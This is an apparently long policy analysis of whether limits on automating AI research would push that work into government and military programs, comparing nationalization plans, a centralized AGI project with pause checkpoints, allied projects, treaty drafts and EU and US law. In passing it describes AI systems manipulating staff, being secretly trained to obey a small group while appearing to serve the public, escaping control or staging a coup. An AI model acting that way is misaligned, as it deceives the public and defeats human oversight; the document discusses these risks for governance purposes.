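The displacement argument assumes that research becomes more dangerous when it moves to the state. Some people would welcome the move because they trust a public program more than companies that compete for profit. In the notation used earlier, they think *k*, the relative harm of state work, is below 1. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

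Supporters disagree about which kind of state program should be trusted with this research. Some want public ownership as a check on rich owners, and others want a single secure project that has room to slow down. Another proposal would share control with American allies, and one from 2024 was for a national effort to beat China.

### Public ownership against private power

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in *Zeteo* on October 30, 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He cites a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and still works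 there. In a follow-up three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls ownership a "sovereignty question" and says the owners should get nothing, unlike the French firms that received huge payments when France nationalized them in the 1980s. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense.

Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". But a seizure of AI companies under the defense law he chose could hand them to the agencies he distrusts, unless Congress gave the companies to a civilian body.

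In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose civilian control. After the two companies failed financially, the government would split each in half. The research staff would become national laboratories under congressional oversight, and the data centers would operate like water or electricity utilities. The laboratories would stop pursuing AGI and limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. This plan would move the research to the state, but it would probably reduce the automated training of successor models. The work would enter a state security program only if Congress placed the laboratories under a security agency, such as the one that oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

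Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would keep the same researchers working at the same companies but give the public half the ownership and a large say in decisions. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, the bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares to block harmful decisions.

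A public stake may also make the government less willing to restrain the companies. The fund would initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, and a limit on research could reduce that payment. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn that companies expect to gain more from policies that protect the government's investment than they give up.

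In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects every version of state ownership. He argues that officials, rather than market competition, would decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. In *Who should own AI?* (2026), the columnist Vikram Khanna similarly wants the state to be a referee rather than the main player. Thierer's objection is strong if the aim is better products, but weaker against people who want automated successor training to slow down, since they would count some of the lost innovation as a benefit.

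### A single project that can slow down

Companies that want to be careful have to worry about less careful competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without fear of losing to a domestic rival. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create such a project, but proposes seven safety features in case it does.

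She begins with how warnings would reach leaders. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. These reporting thresholds would be well below the pause thresholds, to leave time to act. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modeled on CRITIC, the government's system for intelligence emergencies. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought the work was unsafe could take the dispute to a panel, where someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous.

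Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once by contacting a designated senior colleague. That colleague would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would decide when to resume. Even if nobody raised a concern, work would stop at four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before the model received wider access to systems, data or computing power. To continue, the team would need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses.

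The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and a supermajority would have to approve continuing past a checkpoint. Congress would give it legal power to forbid a training run or a use of a model. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, by comparison, can inspect nuclear weapons sites but can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy. The AI board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to others, to keep it from becoming too powerful.

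Two more teams would check the project from inside. Auditors would examine whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Risk monitors would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. The monitors would not help manage the risks, so that a wish to continue the project would not bias their estimates.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate intelligence division to track foreign progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of a model, a threatened attack or a coup by insiders. She would keep it apart from the people building the models, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She also wants a team, perhaps at a national laboratory, to develop ways of verifying compliance with an international limit on AI, including controls built into chips. This team could work under looser secrecy than the main project and cooperate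 with similar teams abroad.

The last feature is a plan for automated research, which deals directly with successor training. The board would set red lines on how much authority AI systems could have and a hard limit on how much they could speed up the work. If they made development 30 times faster, reviewing it might take people 30 times as many hours or more. The project would also prepare a list of safety problems for automated researchers to work on. A single project has its clearest advantage in the speed limit, because a company that adopted the same limit would fall behind any competitor that did not.

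That advantage applies only to domestic competition. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of a foreign adversary might lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when its tests were inconclusive. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that if a government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find pausing politically harder, even with a larger lead.

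The safety features also depend on planning. If research moved into an agency through an exemption or a contract after a ban on private work, it would have no board, checkpoints or speed limit unless somebody had prepared them. A good design for a national project is therefore poor evidence that *k* would be low for displaced research.

### Concentrated power and fewer critics

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves aside the danger that a single project would give a few people too much power. Forethought cites this danger as its main reason for thinking that centralization would probably do more harm than good, though it calls this conclusion very uncertain.

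They describe three ways in which a single project would concentrate power. The project would hold the resources that several companies now hold separately. Without competitors, it would have little need to sell its best models and could keep them for its own use, leaving everyone else with weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, because several projects would have to share one president's attention. A small group inside the project or the government might then be able to stage a coup with AI systems that nobody outside could match. The group might even train the systems to appear to serve the public while secretly obeying particular people. With only one project, fewer independent experts would be able to discover this.

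*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a premise that supporters of a national project often use, that superintelligence could defeat a foreign army. The paper argues that if this is true, the few people who controlled the superintelligence would have an equally decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

Supporters of a state project can propose checks and balances, or a requirement that the project let private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought thinks such arrangements would help but be fragile. A state project would share its models only because of a policy the government could reverse, whereas a company sells its models because it needs the money to survive.

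The loss of outside criticism is harder to repair from within. Worried staff can raise concerns through internal channels for dissent, but Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using agencies' existing channels. Rival companies have a commercial motive to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Some of the resulting criticism is bad, but the critics do not work for the organization they are criticizing.

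### Sharing the project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for an allied public–private partnership, partly because several democracies together are less likely to misuse a project than one government alone. The United States would lead, allied governments would share the cost, and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI would take part for profit. The partnership would begin with one pilot model and build a larger computing cluster for each new generation if the previous one had gone well. Belfield expected a single training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, which few companies could afford.

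He ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best:

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoids provoking conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resists misuse by those in charge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgments, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. They place a national project ahead of private companies on theft and accidents but behind them on races, war and abuse of power. This suggests that *k* has no single value for a national project and depends on which of those harms one fears most.

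Belfield thinks allies would make the project less threatening, because a leader would struggle to secretly persuade several governments to join a surprise attack. The partnership would also have to tell its members about planned large training runs, and could pass some of that information to a worried adversary. But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, in consultation with its partners, and to keep the computing clusters on American soil. The allies' strongest threat would be to withdraw, which would matter most while the project still needed their chips and chipmaking machines.

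Belfield acknowledges the risk of mismanagement. His closest model for a partnership is the F-35 fighter program, a US-led project in which allies share the costs and benefits. That program is notorious for delays and overspending. He expects a partnership to be more bureaucratic than a market and worries that it would impose a single approach to training. The strictest security would require windowless rooms, travel restrictions and intrusive background checks, which would make researchers harder to recruit and would slow their work.

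### Ending private training without a ban

Either project could stop companies from training frontier models even if Congress had never restricted them. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the Defense Production Act might allow this. It lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defense, and control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities those contracts require. If the government claimed most of the country's advanced computing power for its own project, no one else would have enough for their largest training runs. The companies would remain privately owned and legally free to train models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

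Belfield would reach the same result through chip sales. Manufacturers would offer their newest chips to the partnership first and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. Licensed users could have the older chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Companies could join the partnership, train smaller models, or build products on its models.

In both plans the state program causes the limit on companies, which is the reverse of the displacement argument. Frontier training could therefore move to the state even if Congress rejected every proposed restriction. But some research would stay private under a state monopoly on computing power, because companies could still look for better algorithms with the chips they had.

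### A national race and its rivals

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made the most aggressive proposal when it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The usual argument for such a race is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, so a democracy should build it before China does. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month after the recommendation that this view was gaining influence but had not yet greatly changed policy.

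Katzke and Futerman accept the premise about military advantage for the sake of argument and use it to argue against the race. If a rival believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have good reason to sabotage or bomb the data centers before the project was finished. Good security could stop the rival from stealing the research to keep pace, as the Soviet Union did by spying on the original Manhattan Project, but the rival would then have a stronger motive to attack.

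They also deny that a race is inevitable. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which, as in Carlsmith's example, holding back is best only if the rival does too. In their version, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9, *p* would have to be above one half, and a government would want much better evidence of its rival's restraint.

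China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). If that is right, an American crash program could prompt China to start racing. Forethought also expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal models, but allows that if China lacked the computing power to keep up, a project that pooled Western chips could build a longer lead and use part of it to work on safety.

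### When both sides would prefer the state

Forethought lists ways its own conclusion could be wrong, and several of them, if true, should change the minds of critics of a state project. One is that regulation fails to stop companies from racing. If a licensing agency could impose the same pause thresholds and speed limits on every developer, a single project would lose its main benefit. Another is that only a single project could be secure enough. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services, but Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies at once.

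Rivals would also have to stay calm, either because they could not compete or because they could verify what the project was doing. And the project would need limits on its power. Forethought suggests that it only run the first, largest stage of training and test the resulting models for safety. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. These limits, together with a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes, would answer much of the objection about concentrated power if the project still obeyed its rules once it had the country's most capable AI systems. Forethought has not seen a plan that would reliably make it do so.

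Even if all these conditions held, people could disagree about which danger is worse. The Forethought paper puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is one reason it treats a coup as the greater concern. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent might reasonably accept a more powerful government in exchange for a project that could stop.

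## The case that any limit must bind governments as well

Supporters of a state project want a government to automate AI research more carefully than companies would. Others think nobody should do it yet, including governments. They see the movement of this research into state programs as the result of a badly drafted limit. Work can lawfully move to a security agency only if the limit doesn't cover the agency, so they argue that the limit should cover state programs from the start.

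A limit that also bound governments would cover both *s*, the state work that would happen anyway, and *d*, the work that a limit on companies would push into state programs. In the earlier example, a company-only limit cut total harm from 2 to 1.6, and all the remaining harm came from state research. Suppose the limit also bound the agency, but the agency secretly continued a quarter of that research. Harm would fall to 0.4, or to 0.8 if secrecy doubled the danger again. Even imperfect compliance would therefore reduce harm substantially, at least for dangers that grow in proportion to the amount of research.

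### A halt compared with a national project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four futures. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control. In the future they favor, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They then use it to impose a halt that could last decades. In the second future, the US government races to build superintelligence and tries to control everyone else's AI. In the third, companies keep developing AI with little government interference. In the fourth, rival states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

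| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' own judgments. The authors rate a national project no better than private companies on loss of control, whereas Belfield ranked it safer. If the authors are right, moving research to the state would leave the risk of losing control about as high as before, reduce misuse, and make war and tyranny more likely.

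Barnett and Scher list seven ways a national project could fail, including China overtaking it, a war that the project provokes, an AI with the wrong goals and a seizure of power at home. Any one of them would defeat the project. For example, if a project had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, it would avoid all seven only about 48 percent of the time.

Barnett and Scher see one way in which a national project could help. If it had absorbed the other American developers, there would be fewer organizations to stop, and its staff could switch to designing technology to enforce a halt. If this were likely to happen, displacement would be less worrying. But the project's leaders would have to recognize that their own strategy was too dangerous, and might have to give up power. Barnett and Scher leave open how to bring that about. A halt that one country imposed after winning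 a race would also depend on that country's dominance. They prefer a treaty with "symmetric compliance requirements", under which every party accepts the same duties.

### What the proposals say about governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It binds governments directly. Each party promises that it "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and that it will prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so.

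The more practical articles repeat this double promise. No state could conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. States would also have to refrain from prohibited research, which could include better methods of training general-purpose AI. The research article does not mention AI systems that do the research themselves, but it would cover the automated training of successor systems because of what that work is meant to produce.

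The draft's focus on training new models is now dated. Scher and colleagues chose it because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much themselves. They warned that once models could, governments would also have to control how existing models were used. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point has arrived or is close. An agency with a 2026 model could use it to develop better training methods without starting a forbidden training run. That would still break the research ban, but it would be harder to notice than a training run.

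Militaries and intelligence agencies appear by name only in the commentary on the draft. Scher and colleagues expect these agencies to resist monitoring of their data centers, so sensitive sites could have lighter inspection, though not an exemption. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment might look unfair and weaken the agreement.

Leahy and Alfour, who argue for a worldwide prohibition, suggest sanctions or tariffs on countries that put general-purpose AI into military command and control. But the 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence does not mention companies or governments, so an official could endorse it and still consider a military laboratory an exception.

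The Sanders–Casar bill is similarly ambiguous. Sanders's Senate office blames "Big Tech oligarchs" in its September 2026 release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and does not mention the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Yet according to the release, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". American negotiators would find it awkward to ask China to restrain its army if courts read "person or entity" in the bill as excluding the American army.

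### Why one exemption invites another

A state that exempts its own agencies gives its rivals a reason to exempt theirs. If Washington stopped American companies from automating AI research but let the Pentagon continue, Beijing could not assume that the United States had stopped.

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how a military exemption could lead a rival to race. In the version where racing alone has a payoff of 9, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose a law covering everyone would make Beijing 70 percent confident that the United States had stopped. If the law exempted the Pentagon, and Beijing saw a 40 percent chance that the Pentagon would use the exemption, Beijing's confidence would fall to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, and racing would become its better choice.

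With Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, where the payoff for racing alone is only 2, Beijing would still hold back, because a one-in-nine chance of American restraint would be enough. An exemption therefore does the most damage when a country stands to gain a lot by racing alone, which is also when its security agencies have the strongest case for one.

Leahy and Alfour propose reciprocal agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so no country has to go first. They would support a single country's ban on superintelligence, since they think an uncontrollable system threatens whoever builds it. But they object to one country alone restricting what they call precursors, the tools and techniques that lead to superintelligence and are also useful in war, science and business. Automated successor training would presumably count as a precursor. On their reasoning,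 a domestic ban on it would be a kind of unilateral disarmament unless rivals accepted the same limit.

Barnett and Scher are more willing to let the United States move first. They think a domestic halt could gain time for negotiations and would be a "clear and costly signal" that Washington took the danger seriously. That time might be short, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If government programs were exempt, Washington would also give up much less by sending the signal, because companies would bear the losses while the state kept its own program.

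A limit that covers governments is hard to enforce because no higher authority can force a great power to comply. Finke considers a limit on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries, and assumes that they cannot switch off one another's data centers, so the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to a country's reputation. A government that changed its mind about AI might cheat if it had no lawful way out, so Finke recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so the signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began catching up. The right to withdraw makes it easier for a government to accept limits on its own military, but its rivals can never be sure of more than four months of restraint.

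### The missing substitute

History gives some reason to doubt that governments would accept such limits. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager know of no clear case in which great powers agreed to hold back a potent military technology without having a substitute for it (*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024).

The precedents that Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite mostly fit this pattern. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons while keeping nuclear ones. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but these were not weapons, and most users could switch to substitutes. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required its signatories to scrap dozens of warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the superpowers to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. But every signatory of the naval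 treaty kept a navy, and each superpower could still deploy up to 6,000 warheads. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show that a mechanism is feasible, but not that it would work for AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think only four arrangements could govern AI in states' military sectors:

- a non-proliferation system with rules on use;
- intrusive monitoring of AI development in every country;
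- an international monopoly on the most advanced AI;
- the dominance of one power.

Non-proliferation is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent, but it works by keeping newcomers out. If an AI version followed the nuclear model, the leading powers, the United States and China, would keep their own programs, which is the exemption MIRI's researchers want to avoid. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a general limit, but states would have to give up some sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

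One reply is that armed forces do have a substitute in AI that people direct. The MIRI draft would let states keep running existing models and develop systems for particular tasks. An army could use these for logistics or translation without letting any of them design a successor. The draft's low training limit weakens this reply, because it was already slightly below the computing used for near-frontier models in 2025. Armed forces would have to give up stronger models that they might well be able to control, along with the ones they could not.

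A more ambitious reply is that a system nobody can control is a poor weapon. Leahy and Alfour say a superintelligence could stage a coup against the government that built it. Barnett and Scher argue that a very advanced AI would probably have its own goals, so building one to gain a decisive military advantage may be a fundamentally flawed plan. A government that believed this would see little to gain from an exemption, and the lack of a substitute would matter much less.

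This argument is good about the end of the process but weaker about the next step. Automated research might produce several generations of useful and obedient models before a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities before training it. That is a reason to stop early, but a government that cannot tell where the danger begins may also decide that one more generation is safe, particularly if it thinks a rival will build that generation anyway.

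Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led countries to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive, citing President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was one in three or higher. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, those inspections apply mainly to regional powers, and the great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. Inspections are even harder to accept for cyber weapons, which lose most of their value once a rival knows about them.

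### What Washington and Beijing have said

In public remarks in September 2026, President Trump treated superintelligence as a prize. On September 13, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Nine days later, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and rejected global control of the technology, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

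Xi Jinping was more cautious when he visited Washington later that week. He told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). His tone was closer to MIRI's position, but a Chinese military program could continue under that principle as long as officers remained in charge of it.

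Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither measure limits what a government may build. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Still, regular talks would give the two governments a place to discuss a reciprocal limit if they came to want one.

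Governments would first have to agree on what to call the technology they are limiting. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump signed an executive order replacing the older term on September 29, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If the new name covers everything from a chatbot upward, a treaty banning superintelligence needs its own definition. The MIRI draft defines it as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An army has little reason to seek permission to build such a system, but it would have plenty of use for the stronger models that the draft forbids as steps toward it.

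## Whether American and European AI laws leave security agencies free

The displacement argument assumes that a limit binds companies but not the state. None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States would stop a defense agency from training a large model on its own computers and having that model design and train the next one, if the agency never sold either. But they would not stop a company either, because they mostly require companies to assess risks and publish what they do about them. The agency's freedom therefore gives nobody a reason to move research there at present. It would matter under a ban, but it is unclear whether the bans that members of Congress proposed in 2026 would bind the government.

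### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. Most of its duties fall on providers, and its definition of a provider includes any "public authority, agency or other body". A government agency therefore has to comply unless another clause exempts it.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts security agencies. Under it, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. The main exclusion covers AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", again regardless of who does so. It also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it only for those purposes.

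Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes a company that runs a system exclusively for a defense ministry, as well as the ministry itself. This leaves much less room for the reasoning that the EU's Court of Justice used in *Privacy International* (2020). That case concerned British rules that made phone and internet companies pass bulk data to the intelligence services. Britain argued that national security put the matter outside EU privacy law, but the court disagreed because the rules governed what private companies did with their customers' data.

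Recital 24, an explanatory passage that guides courts but creates no duties of its own, gives the reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone, and international law is a better framework for military AI, including AI used in killing. The recital also explains what happens to a dual-use system:

- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the company must comply with the Act, but an army may still use the system for defense without following it.
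- If an army takes over a civilian system, with or without changes, its military use is outside the Act.
- If anyone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, that user must make it comply. Police work counts as another purpose.

Under the EU AI Act, a defense ministry could buy a commercial model that meets every requirement and use it to train a successor that is exempt. The Act would apply to the successor if the ministry later lent it to the police.

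Companies can also use two research exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. When AI systems automate the training of a successor, almost all of that work happens before the successor is released or put into service.

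Companies that sell large models still have less freedom than these clauses suggest. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess and reduce the risks from its development as well as its use. How far this duty reaches into research that Article 2(8) protects is debatable, but a company with a frontier model on the European market has to answer that question, which doesn't arise for an agency that never sells a model.

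### A general-purpose model built only for defense

The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI model, the product of training, from an AI system, the application built around it. The main exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems, and general-purpose models have their own chapter of rules. Whether that chapter applies to a model built only for defense depends on how a defense ministry obtains it.

The EU AI Act's model rules do not cover a ministry that trains a model and keeps it for its own use. They apply only once a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity".

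The law is less certain when a ministry buys a model from a contractor, because the sale looks like commercial supply. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Read literally, the Act would require the contractor to notify the European Commission and evaluate the model, even though the military system containing it was exempt. The drafters could easily have avoided this by writing "AI systems or AI models" in the defense exclusion, as they did in both research exclusions, but the defense exclusion doesn't mention models.

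The ministry would still have the better case. Article 2(3) opens by protecting national security powers "in any event", which is broad enough to cover models. The EU treaties, which outrank the Act, also let a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It would also be odd for a law to exempt a military system but regulate its main component. Only the Court of Justice could settle the question, and a government has little reason to bring it a case about a secret model.

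### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, differs from most AI laws by focusing first on public authorities. Article 3 applies it to them and to private actors working on their behalf, and gives countries more choice about how to deal with other private companies.

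The same article then exempts most security work. Under Article 3(2), countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, such as an intelligence agency's AI project, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defense altogether, including an army's AI project, and doesn't mention those other duties.

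Article 3(3) also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An army's work on training a successor model would therefore fall outside the convention on both grounds. A civilian ministry's work might also be excluded if the ministry did not make the new model available for use.

### California, New York and Illinois

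American states have so far written most of the country's binding rules on frontier AI. California came first with SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026.

Gluck's chart in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the two laws' definitions side by side. In both states, a frontier developer is a "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose gross annual revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities when they do academic research.

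A federal agency does not fit these definitions well. Courts do not usually count it as a person, and it has a budget from Congress instead of revenues. Illinois probably covers the same developers as California, since its transparency rules are substantially identical, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. Illinois also requires outside audits, which California and New York left optional, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

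These laws cover AI that a company uses only inside its own offices, which is where companies train successor models. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months. The public sees less than it would have under a July 2025 draft, in which developers would have posted these assessments on their websites, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final law also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

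None of this would make a company stop, and none of it affects the businesses that supply computing power. CSIS notes that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on those suppliers as well, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under a rule like that, a regulator might at least have learned through the supplier that an agency was renting a commercial data center.

### What the state laws do with federal work

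The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk to exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The definition otherwise covers the risk of a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

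This clause exempts a kind of risk but not the company. A developer that sells to the Pentagon still has to publish a framework, but the framework need not cover risks from the Pentagon's lawful use of the model. It is less clear how the clause applies to research that a company performs for an agency. If the agency directs the project, the company can argue that any risk comes from federal activity. That argument is weaker if the agency only helps fund research that the company would have done anyway.

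California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An agency could therefore override the state's reporting duties for a project by including a secrecy term in the contract.

The exclusion may also weaken protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk would not cover an employee's concerns about an agency's lawful project. The employee could still claim protection for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a lawful federal project may not involve one. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

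### Federal immunity from state law

California could not bind the Department of Defense by amending SB 53 to name it. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Supreme Court has long held that a state cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly allows it.

*Hancock v. Train* (1976) shows how clearly Congress must agree before a state can regulate federal agencies. Kentucky wanted federal facilities, including the Army base at Fort Knox, to obtain state permits for their air pollution. The Clean Air Act already required such facilities to comply with state pollution rules. The Supreme Court decided that they had to meet the state's emission limits but did not need permits, because Congress had not plainly required them. Congress amended the act to require permits in 1977. A state AI law would be harder to enforce against federal agencies than Kentucky's permit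 system was, because Congress has not told them to follow state AI laws.

The immunity also protects federal sites that private contractors run. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Court let Ohio apply a workers' compensation rule to the operator of a federal nuclear plant, but only because Congress had clearly permitted it. Contractors operate the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, including Lawrence Livermore in California. If the Energy Department had AI systems train their successors at Livermore, SB 53 would not apply, even though a private employer paid the researchers.

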